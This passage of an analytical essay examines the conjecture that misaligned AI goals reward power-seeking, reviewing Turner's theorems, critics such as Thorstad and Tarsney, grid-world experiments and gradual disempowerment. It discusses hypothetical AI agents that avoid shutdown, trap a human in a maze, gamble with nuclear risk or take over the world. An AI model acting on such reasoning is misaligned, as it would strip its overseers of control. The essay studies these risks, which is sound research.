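For most goal distributions, then, the larger group is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal ending. "Most" refers to the vote among permutations of rewards described earlier. If an ending in the larger group but outside the copy is the single best ending for some goal, the vote isn't tied in at least one orbit.

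A corollary concerns shutdown. Suppose a machine can either stay off forever or settle in one of nine other states, and each of the ten states has a different reward. Being off has the highest reward in one-tenth of the permutations of these rewards, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other nine-tenths.

The theorem shows where an agent tends to end up, but not how it gets there. A patient robot tends not to idle forever in the middle of a particular room, although it may well pass through. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave that state, so it can only avoid ending up there by never entering it. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for agents with any degree of patience, but it requires closer symmetries between what the agent can do after one action and after another, which they describe as hard to satisfy.

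All these results are about optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that most real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that most misaligned goals reward a takeover. The nine places where the machine could settle might all be harmless, such as corners of a locked warehouse. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents following optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. But they say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. The theorem therefore gives little support to premises 8 and 9. It doesn't address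 the weak reading, because showing that many goals reward power doesn't show that catastrophes come only from seeking it.

### How far would an agent go?

The best-known argument that AI systems would seek power predates the theorem and relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides this idea into the claims that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it, and that many would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support the first claim, while the case for catastrophe requires the third, which is the strongest.

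Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In Turner's formal work, a reward function includes everything the agent cares about, so these concerns would be part of Thorstad's goal, and not robbing the bank could be optimal. Thorstad's objection then becomes that many goals may include enough concern for people to make a takeover unattractive.

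A misaligned goal can be almost right, which counts against the strong reading. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, but it isn't obvious that it would overthrow humanity. He describes two more serious faults that might lead an agent to do so: giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, and valuing something else so much that the achievable gains outweigh that harm.

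The tea goal can have the latter fault even if each cup adds little value. Suppose the system values human control at 100 points. If tea can never be worth more than 5 points in total, taking over to increase tea drinking would lower the system's total score. But if each cup is worth a hundredth of a point without limit, taking over raises the score once it yields more than 10,000 additional cups. Turner's remark that only a very small set of objectives is safe to maximise is plausible if most goals are unlimited in this way. Thorstad and Turner therefore disagree mainly about which errors are likely.

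Thorstad thinks that advanced systems are unlikely to make such extreme errors, because language models understand moral instructions much better than the simple agents usually used to illustrate the problem. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act if it could carry one out. It also does not bear directly on the conjecture, which is about what misaligned goals reward, not how common misaligned systems will be.

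### Avoiding shutdown without a takeover

Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about the wrong behaviour. A system trying to disempower humanity would have a reason to resist shutdown, but a system can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is useful for saving whales or helping people too, so a theorem about keeping options open doesn't show what the agent will use them for.

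One could try to bridge the gap by arguing that an agent keeps the most options open by taking everything. Thorstad cites Gallow's reply that disempowering people might remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. This reply is convincing if the agent kills people, but an agent could also take control and leave them alive. In Turner's story of the stolen settlement, the new occupier can still move out and let the owner have the land, while the owner can no longer do much with it. Taking control like this would preserve the agent's options and remove other people's.

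Thorstad also objects to the counting. He imagines adding *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless internal states such as counting sheep, to an agent's environment. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If it could settle in any of 97 Dreamland states or three states elsewhere, and each had an independent random reward, the best state would be in Dreamland 97% of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, entering Dreamland would then be optimal for most goals.

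Thorstad thinks this is a problem for the theorem's defenders. If they accept the result, designers can prevent power-seeking by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that any sensible agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, they can't also rely on the number of ways to stay switched on. Turner's earlier answer about shutdown states suggests one reply, that each agent's architecture determines which states its reward function can distinguish. A defender could also reply that, in the real world, an agent outside Dreamland could build a similar set of internal states, so Dreamland wouldn't offer more variety. But both replies make the conclusion depend on a particular machine and its surroundings, so neither supports a general claim about most goals.

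Thorstad's final objection is that an agent follows its own goal, not a permutation of it. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in one room and 1 to each of two states in another. It will shut down, although most ways of rearranging these values would make it stay on. Thorstad compares this with his choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more permutations that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

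This objection doesn't affect the weak reading, which doesn't depend on how common dangerous goals are. The strong reading is more vulnerable because it needs some way of counting misaligned goals. Giving every permutation equal weight may not be the right way to count them, because designers usually aim for a good reward function.

### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of premise 7. He replaces Turner's endless streams of reward with a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. Its preferences are random in the sense that every rearrangement of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no preferences are ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

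Tarsney measures power by the *lotteries* an agent can choose, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries expand the agent's choices in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it. Tarsney admits that these results are elementary but doesn't think they are trivial in the way Gallow describes. They imply that an agent will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain power. They also give some support to more specific claims. For example, survival is useful for most goals because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing.

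However, real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and then it may not be clear which position has more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leave the others with a sixth each. The better position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

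| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds one outcome worthless and the rest perfect | 1 | 5/6 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and the rest worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that, with such minimal assumptions about preferences, no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict what random agents are likely to choose. If misaligned goals vary widely, this is a problem for premise 7, because "gaining power" may not pick out one of the available actions.

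The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than to have it, and almost absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks his results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems with a good chance of gaining nearly complete control. They would be much less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents can't hope to come close to that.

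A chance at absolute power is not always worth taking. Suppose an agent values complete control at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If it values leaving people in charge at 0.9, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If that value is 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough. Premise 9 therefore depends on how much of its misaligned goal the agent can achieve under human control, and on its chance of taking over successfully. Assuming a perfect plan overstates that chance for less capable systems.

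Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power in this way than to like it, so agents might still be more likely than not to seek power. But he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random preferences, and he leaves open when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. He aims to show that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still count this idea among the challenges to aligning AI with human values.

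### From rewards to trained systems

The argument so far is about what a reward function would make optimal. Turner later warned that a trained system need not pursue this. He says that a reward in reinforcement learning is often more like a learning rate for a single example, which sets how strongly that example changes the system. If a robot earns a reward whenever it reaches its charging dock, training strengthens whatever led it there, which might be a desire to be at the dock or a habit of following a yellow line on the floor.

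The conjecture can still hold as a claim about optimal policies despite the warning, because a reward function can have a catastrophic optimal policy even if no system trained on it would ever follow that policy. But the warning rules out the easiest way to derive predictions about real systems from the conjecture, and it weakens the case for Turner's 75% claim that agents trained on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over. Predicting a takeover would require knowing what the training had produced.

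In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems beyond optimal agents to what they call *retargetable* decision-makers. Roughly, a decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can lead it to different outcomes. The parameters might be rewards but don't have to be.

The earlier example of the cell, the kitchen and the bedroom shows why the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose it always settles in the place with the second-highest reward. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it still ends up outside the cell in four of the six possible arrangements. An agent that always chose the lowest reward would do so equally often. But the result doesn't apply to a machine built to enter the cell whatever its parameters, because that machine isn't retargetable.

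This approach doesn't assume that a trained system maximises reward, but it still gives all parameter settings equal weight. Training doesn't select settings that way, so Thorstad's objection about permutations applies here too. Krakovna and János Kramár addressed part of it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training has given an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under their simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, because staying on serves many of the goals that fit its training.

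## When an agent's power and human power move together or apart

Turner and his co-authors left open when an agent that gains power takes it from people. The conjecture depends on the answer, because it blames catastrophes on power-seeking, and an agent's power and human power could in principle change independently. There are four combinations:

| | Human power falls | Human power does not fall |
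|---|---|---|
| The agent's power rises | A paperclip maximiser takes over the world | An AI takes control of a region that people can never reach or be affected by |
| The agent's power does not rise | An AI mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war | An AI does nothing |

On the weak reading, a catastrophic policy that is optimal for a non-malicious goal should resemble the takeover. But the conjecture is about why an agent acts as it does, and the outcomes in the table don't settle that, because an agent can seek power and fail to get it, or gain power it had no reason to want.

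### Ogre and Giant

Turner argues that power-seekers come into conflict, using the example of two agents, Ogre and Giant, which both receive reward for gaining power. To show that identical reward functions don't guarantee cooperation, Turner first considers two agents that receive reward for drinking coffee. They compete because neither can drink a cup that the other has drunk. Their goals are indexical, meaning that each goal refers to the agent that has it. For Turner, two agents are aligned with each other only if they want to steer towards the same futures, and the coffee drinkers don't, because each wants a future in which it has the coffee.

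Most goals Ogre might have need resources, so Giant protects its own power by keeping Ogre away from them. Ogre could achieve more if Giant weren't there, so it can gain power by dethroning Giant. Turner admits that most agents don't want power for its own sake, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to them because they compete for the same resources, such as the steel that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both need.

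In most finite Markov decision processes, no reward function's optimal value equals the agent's power in every state, because power can drop faster from one state to the next than optimal value can while the agent acts optimally. Turner says this doesn't matter here, since some reward function still has a unique optimal policy that leads to the states with the most power.

The argument holds only when resources are scarce. Suppose two farmers share an island with 100 fields and each can work 10. Neither has a reason to push the other out. If both build machines that let them work 80 fields each, they want 160 in total and have a reason to fight. Turner allows for this when he says that power-seekers may take a while to come into conflict and tend to push others down "after a certain point", but he doesn't say where that point is.

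### POWER with other players

In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos tried to make the idea precise in a research project that Turner mentored. The original version of POWER is the average, over many goals, of what an agent could achieve, and it treats everyone else as part of the environment. For several agents, Stavrianos and Turner adopted a definition that takes the other agents' strategies as given and measures how well an agent could respond to them. Turner had first thought that power in this setting might mean being able to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but he decided this wasn't quite right.

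They use a *Bayesian game*. Chance gives each player *i* a type, *t*ᵢ, which can stand for the player's goal. All the players then choose their actions once, independently of each other, and each player's reward depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. If σ describes how each player acts given their type, then

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i, a_i, a_{-i}) \mid t_i\right]\right],$$

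where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the other players under σ. Stavrianos gives the example of a group project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates carry out your instructions, lowest if they sabotage you, and usually somewhere in between if they pursue their own interests.

The main result is about *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, *c*. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because a player's POWER is the best they could get against the others' strategies, so it is at least what they actually get. Since the players' actual rewards add up to *c*, their total POWER equals *c* only if everyone is already responding as well as possible.

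Matching pennies shows how the total can exceed *c*. Ann and Ben each show a coin. If the coins match, Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 1, and otherwise the reverse happens, so *c* is 0.

| Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always heads | Toss the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss the coin | Toss the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

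In the first row, either player could win every time against an opponent who always shows heads. In the last row, neither can exploit the other. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. He connects this with Turner's picture of agents that don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

The table also shows a limit to this result. When Ben starts tossing his coin, Ann's POWER falls from 1 to 0, but Ben's stays at 1. In a game with a single round, a player's POWER depends only on the other players' strategies, so a player who improves their play lowers the others' POWER without raising their own. One player's gain equals the others' loss only if we compare two situations that have the same constant total and in which everyone is at equilibrium. Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to games with many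 moves, where players could pass from one situation to another.

A reader was underwhelmed by the theorem and thought it obvious that playing a constant-sum game better leaves the other players less able to get what they want. Turner replied that the theorem had surprised him, because he had at first expected the players' total power to be constant whatever their strategies. He was also pleased to have proved something about rivalry using a notion of power that matches the one in his single-agent results.

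A more serious problem is that a constant total assumes the players are rivals. If every gain for one player is a loss for the others, an ambitious player is clearly dangerous even without the theorem. The assumption also rules out anything that is bad for everyone, such as an asteroid or a nuclear war. Common-payoff games, where all players always receive the same reward, are the opposite extreme. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two kinds of game as limiting cases of a more general relationship between how well the players' interests agree and how scarce POWER is. The relationship between people and an AI with a misaligned goal would usually fall between these extremes, where the theorem doesn't apply.

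### A human and an AI in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, studied the cases in between by experiment in 2022. His small grid worlds contain two agents, H for a human and A for an AI. He assumed that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do. H therefore learns first, finding the best policy for each of many random reward functions while A moves at random. H's policies then stay fixed, and A learns the best response to each of them for random reward functions of its own. H's POWER in a state *s* is

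$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s,\gamma \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right].$$

H continues with the policy π_H that was best before A learned anything, while A now follows π_A, so the value here is not optimal. The formula measures how well a person would do if they kept their old habits in a world that an AI has come to dominate.

The first of these worlds was a three-by-three grid, with 81 combinations of the two agents' positions. When the agents always had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every state. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and H in a corner (0.921) than with their positions swapped (0.914), because A could use the central position better. When their reward functions were independent, the correlation between their POWER across states was about −0.5. States that gave A more POWER tended to give H less,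 although their goals were not opposed. Giving the agents identical rewards about a fifth of the time, and independent ones otherwise, raised the correlation to zero.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells and kept their goals independent. They varied how far ahead the agents planned and whether both could occupy the same cell at once. The correlations between the agents' POWER were as follows:

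| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a cell gave short-sighted agents a common interest in staying apart, since both had less POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way. This made the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, the same rule made it more negative. A had its highest POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and A was close enough to shut H in. Signs of this trapping option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

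Blocking the corridor would also reduce A's freedom, because A would have to stand at the entrance. A reader had asked Harris about a similar trade-off in buying a used car. A buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000 gives up options but may get a better deal as a result. Harris replied that A values being *able* to block the corridor, and that whether blocking it is worth the lost freedom depends on the situation.

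The correlation was negative even when the agents could pass through each other, because the rewards belonged to pairs of positions. Whenever A moved, H faced a new set of rewards for the cells around it. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, then in the version where they could share a cell, neither could have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation would have been exactly zero. So the competition came partly from giving each agent goals that depended on where the other was. This is an assumption about the agents' goals, though it may be reasonable for people and an AI on the same planet.

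Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. A correlation of −0.45 means that positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human, but it doesn't show how often an AI pursuing a particular goal would move to those positions, or how much the human would lose. The human in this setting also can't adapt to the AI, which exaggerates the advantage an AI would have if people had time to respond to it.

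### A universe in two halves

Turner's own example of gain without loss is a universe split into two halves, with people in the left half and an AI in the right. People give the AI its goal at the beginning, and after that neither half can affect the other. The AI's utility is the sum of an amount from each half, and so is people's. If the AI chooses its actions by what they will cause, the left half adds a constant to its utility. The AI could turn the whole right half into factories and become enormously powerful, and nobody in the left half would lose anything.

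The AI's goal may still be misaligned. People might have hoped that the right half would be full of flourishing lives, and Turner points out that specifying a goal that produced them would be just as hard as before. The AI would also have as much use for resources as it would anywhere else, so the premise that most misaligned goals reward gaining power can still be true. But the premise that an agent gaining a lot of power takes some of it from people is false here, so the strong reading fails too, since misaligned goals in this universe don't tend to have catastrophic optimal policies. The weak reading still holds, but only because there are no catastrophic policies for it to explain.

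Turner sets aside the possibility that an AI with a different decision theory might commit itself to lowering people's utility unless things in their half went as it preferred. He concludes that the danger from power-seeking isn't intrinsic to the alignment problem, because it also depends on the environment. He thinks a smart AI in the same universe as people would usually, but not necessarily, be a danger to them.

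In real environments, an AI and people can share some things and compete for others. An AI that discovers a cheaper way to desalinate seawater may become more powerful while also making it easier for everyone else to grow food. If it then buys the best farmland, it may undo some of that gain. One could try to get the gain without the loss by making human power the AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure that combines the long-term power of many people, and an AI that maximises it "softly", without pushing it to the limit. The paper suggests that this might be safer than giving an AI a utility function directly.

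Combining people's power into one measure is difficult, however, because helping one person can hurt another. Whether human power has fallen can therefore depend on whose power we measure. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports experiments in grid worlds with several humans and an AI assistant. An assistant that maximised its user's empowerment (roughly, the user's influence over what happens) could significantly reduce another human's influence and rewards. Maximising the humans' joint empowerment lessened the problem, but the user then received less reward.

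### Doing nothing and doing harm on purpose

Turner names two kinds of misaligned goal that don't fit his pattern. The first is a goal for which doing nothing is the only optimal policy. People presumably wanted the AI to do something, so the goal is misaligned, but an AI that does nothing neither gains power nor takes it away. Such goals count against the strong reading only if they are common, and they don't affect the weak reading, which concerns catastrophic policies.

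A commenter on Turner's essay pointed out that doing nothing can be harmful. If somebody took a system that protects the Earth from asteroids and replaced its goal with one that rewards only inaction, the next large asteroid would hit. The commenter argued that replacing the goal could be a catastrophic act. The new policy could also be called catastrophic, at least if we judge a policy by what happens when the system follows it. People lose nearly everything, even though the policy is optimal for a goal that isn't malicious and the system has sought no power. To avoid this counterexample, Turner would have to say that a policy causes only what would not have happened if the system had done nothing. That makes inaction the baseline, and choosing a baseline had already caused problems for impact measures.

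The other exception Turner admits is a malicious goal, which he calls "evil". Its optimal policy is catastrophic for reasons other than power-seeking. An AI with such a goal would probably still gain power so that it could do more harm, and its takeover would look like the paperclip maximiser's in the table. But if it already controlled enough weapons, it might destroy people without gaining more power.

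Turner sets evil goals aside as unrealistic. This is plausible if it means that few people would want to build such an AI, but a mistake could have a similar result. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes how a bug at OpenAI once reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was being trained. Human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the bug pushed the model to produce text as explicit as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. The damage was trivial, and a trained system need not adopt its reward as its goal. Still, an AI that did adopt a reversed reward for human welfare would have an evil goal in Turner's sense, even though nobody intended it.

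### The power grid and the war

If an AI mismanages an electrical grid and triggers a nuclear war, people lose most of their power, and the AI probably does too, since its grid is in ruins. Turner replied to this case that power-seeking tends to be what makes catastrophic policies *optimal*.

The strength of this reply depends on why the AI mismanaged the grid. Suppose its goal is a reliable supply of electricity and it makes an error. Starting a war is a terrible way to pursue that goal, so the policy isn't optimal and the case isn't a counterexample to a conjecture about optimal policies. But the reply only limits what the conjecture covers. It gives no reason to think that errors are rarer or less harmful than takeovers, and *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* says that people concerned with AI risk put too little effort into exploring extremely incompetent failures.

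A reckless AI is harder for Turner to set aside, because an optimal policy can include a gamble with things that the agent itself needs. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 for each year of normal supply. It can raise this to 1.01 by switching off backup power to a military radar station, but every year there is then a one-in-a-thousand chance that a false alarm starts a war, after which it receives nothing. Its expected discounted rewards are these:

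| Discount rate | Keeping the backup power on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 10.01 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 91.9 |

With γ at 0.9, the AI's optimal policy is to switch off the backup power, although this brings a nearly 10% chance of nuclear war over a century. The AI knows the risk and isn't malicious, and it gains only slightly more electricity. With γ at 0.99, it keeps the backup power on.

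Turner defines an aligned goal using policies that stay optimal as the agent comes to care more about the future. This rules out repeating the gamble every year forever, but not taking it once. If the AI could permanently raise its reward by 1% by running a risk only once, even a perfectly patient AI would accept a chance of ruin of just under 1%, because its average reward would still be higher. This optimal policy is dangerous because the goal gives human survival no weight apart from its use in supplying electricity. If such cases are rare, they are consistent with Turner's claim that power-seeking *tends* to be the reason for catastrophe, but he doesn't offer evidence about how rare they are.

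If the extra reward came from something useful for many goals, such as more computing power, the gamble would be an attempt to gain power. After a war, the AI would still have less power than before. A failed attempt to gain power can therefore have the same outcome as a blunder, and only the AI's reasons distinguish them.

A successful takeover can look as if humans lost power and the AI gained none, if we measure too late. Harris suggested to a reader that a paperclip maximiser would first accumulate POWER, for instance by turning the Earth into computers, which would be just as useful for making pins or pencils. It would then use up that POWER making paperclips, giving up options until it had none left. He called this hypothetical, but said anyone could test it on a small scale by plotting an agent's POWER at each state it visits. If he is right, comparing the AI's power before the takeover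 with its power at the end would show no gain, so we have to look at its peak power instead.

### Losing influence by degrees

Turner's argument covers only a single smart AI. In the original essay, he wrote that structural risk, which comes from many people deploying similar agents, was important but outside the essay's scope for now.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe such a risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. People influence these institutions directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the institutions can't function without human work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated.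 That reason becomes weaker if AI systems do the work instead, and as people lose economic importance, they may find it harder to protect themselves by voting.

Whether this is loss without gain depends on whether we count AI systems individually or as a group. Kulveit and colleagues expect power to pass to AI systems, so the group's power would rise as human power fell. But each system may have very little power, and none needs to have sought that result.

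It can also be unclear whether human power has fallen. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they end up with less than they had. Suppose people start with 100 units of resources and AI systems with none, and later people have 150 and AI systems 1,350. People's resources have grown by half, but their share has dropped from 100% to 10%. They are better able to achieve goals that need a fixed amount of resources, such as building a house, but less able to win contests, such as outbidding AI systems for land or deciding what happens to the climate. People's POWER could rise or fall, depending on how many goals of each kind the average includes.

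A loss of influence also has to last to count as a catastrophe for humanity's long-term prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of survivors as losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lacking any realistic means of getting it back. On this account, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered, but handing over a lot of work to AI systems wouldn't permanently disempower them if they could still change the arrangement.

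*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume, explicitly or not, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. In Krook's version, AI systems come to run society and nobody challenges them. This assumption is weak because a slow process gives people time to object. But each step may bring a benefit that people don't want to give up, and people whose work nobody needs can no longer use strikes as pressure. The author of the blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess", a bad outcome with many contributing factors rather than a single cause. If this guess is right, Turner's restriction to a single AI leaves out the most probable kind of failure.

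Extending the conjecture to cover gradual disempowerment would mean counting power-seeking by human organisations as a cause. Companies replace workers with AI systems to gain on their competitors, and governments do it to gain on other governments. Each AI might do exactly what its owner wants, so the catastrophe wouldn't need any AI to have a misaligned goal. This is consistent with the original conjecture, which is only about what misaligned goals reward, but removing every AI's incentive to gain power could leave the process running.

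The same problem affects AUP, which penalises an agent for changing its own power. Suppose a million AI systems each take over one-millionth of the decisions that people now make. Each system's power would change far too little to incur much of a penalty, but together they would have taken over every decision.

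## Whether people who keep power can still achieve what they value

The argument for the weak reading depends on people's long-term attainable utility staying reasonably high for as long as they control the future. If it doesn't, people could suffer a catastrophe without anyone taking control from them, and power-seeking would not explain it. TurnTrout agrees with many writers on AI risk that human values are fragile, which can make the assumption look doubtful, but argues that people's ability to achieve those values is not fragile.

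### Fragile values and robust ability

TurnTrout quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Most people would see little value in that future, even though the mind shares nearly everything they care about.

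Turner replies that human attainable utility "is not so delicate". If people have energy, resources, time, manpower and competence, they can build a better future. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which considers a change in the goal while resources stay the same. Turner asks how changes in the world affect people's ability to achieve the goals they already have.

The same values can be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense and robust in Turner's. Suppose a civilisation divides 100 units of resources between pleasure and variety, and the value is the square root of the product of the two amounts.

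| Who decides | Pleasure | Variety | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with all the resources | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| People who have lost half the resources | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A mind without boredom, with all the resources | 100 | 0 | 0 |

People lose half the value they could achieve if they lose half their resources, but they lose all of it if they hand the resources to a mind with slightly different values. The fragility of human values is therefore a reason to care who has power, which supports Turner's argument.

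### Adding up over space and time

Turner thinks this ability is robust partly because much of what people care about is roughly additive over space and time. Something bad in one place doesn't stop people from making things better elsewhere. Suppose a thousand towns can each contribute 1 unit of value a year, and the value of the world is the total. If a flood permanently ruins one town, people's attainable utility falls by 0.1%. If the value of the world were instead the product of the towns' contributions, the same flood would reduce attainable utility to zero.

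He also says that people have many sources of potential value. Having many sources helps only if one can replace another. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of disappearing for good. The chance of losing a good future is one in 100,000 if any one source is enough for it, but 41% if all five are needed.

Yudkowsky's example suggests that a good future needs variety, since no amount of pleasure makes up for its absence. But people who keep power can supply variety whenever they like. Their attainable utility is in danger only if they lose something both indispensable and irreplaceable. The permanent destruction of ecosystems would be such a loss for someone who thinks no future without wild nature could be good.

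Additivity also has a drawback for Turner, because it makes a small share of the universe worth only a small share of the total. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value adds up across them, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

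Suppose an AI took all the other galaxies and left people in permanent control of this one. People could still do almost everything they now hope to do, but on an additive view they would have lost practically all the value they could have had. So if value is additive, "control of the future" has to mean control of most of the resources anyone can reach. TurnTrout quotes a similar thought from Jessica Taylor, who expects people's share of those resources to roughly match their share of power when space settlement begins.

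### What has already happened

Turner's other main reason is that people often care about the universe more than about its exact history. If human goals were as delicate as those of an agent that wants nobody ever to have tied a shoe, learning of some past event could partly ruin the whole universe for us forever, which he finds unrealistic.

Martín Soto, who commented on TurnTrout's essay, thought this was realistic, given how bad people consider extreme suffering and how much they regret events like the Holocaust. He agreed that such events don't differ in kind from the good things people could still do. But he thought most people count both in the same total, and that past suffering might be so great that it would be hard for the good to outweigh it.

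Suppose past suffering contributes −1,000 to total value and the future can contribute anything from 0 to 400. The best possible total is −600, so Soto may be right that the total can never be positive. But the −1,000 is the same in every possible future, so it doesn't reduce people's ability to make the future better or worse. In the formal work, attainable utility counts only rewards from the present onwards, so it is 400 whatever happened before.

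Soto's objection therefore fails if people want things to go as well as possible from now on, but it succeeds if they want a history whose total value is positive, or one without genocide, because no amount of power can give them that now.

MacAskill describes a related possibility, based on moral views in which good things add value only up to a limit and later good things can't fully make up for bad ones. On these views, an atrocity permanently lowers the value of the best history people can still bring about, even if they remain in control. He thinks this is interesting but probably of little practical importance. Someone with such a view should probably worry more about atrocities over the long term than about a few early ones in a future that otherwise goes very well.

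### Boredom as a way of keeping options open

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, wondered whether human values are as complicated and fragile as they seem. According to self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). Sotala noted that meeting these needs seems to increase a person's attainable utility. Similarly, endless repetition may seem so bad because replaying one experience does nothing to maintain a person's ability to avoid catastrophes.

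TurnTrout found this intriguing but didn't know whether it meant human values were simpler than people had thought, or only that the pressures that selected them were simple. He did think some of our values evolved because they were good rules of thumb for maintaining attainable utility.

People can value something for its own sake even if that value first arose because it was useful. An agent that seeks novelty only because exploration is useful will stop when it has nothing useful left to discover. Suppose reliable machines could deal with every danger while people replayed their favourite experience forever. If people would be content with that, variety matters to them only because it helps keep them safe. Most people would probably still object, which suggests they value variety for its own sake.

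Sotala's suggestion helps Turner more in the case of autonomy. If people want to be in control, having control gives them part of what they want, even if other things go badly. But this supports the premise partly by definition, and it doesn't show that they could achieve anything else they value.

### High power and a lost goal

Turner's premise is about how well people can achieve the human goal, whereas power is an average over many goals. Suppose the human goal is one of ten equally weighted goals, and people can achieve each to a degree of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attainable utility of the human goal falls to 0 while the other nine stay at 0.9, the average only falls to 0.81, so people would keep nine-tenths of their power despite being unable to achieve what they value.

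A high average guarantees something about the human goal only if it is very high. If the human goal has weight *w*, the other goals can contribute at most 1 − *w* to the average. If the average is *P*, the human goal's attainable utility, *a*, must therefore satisfy

$$a \ge \frac{P-(1-w)}{w}.$$

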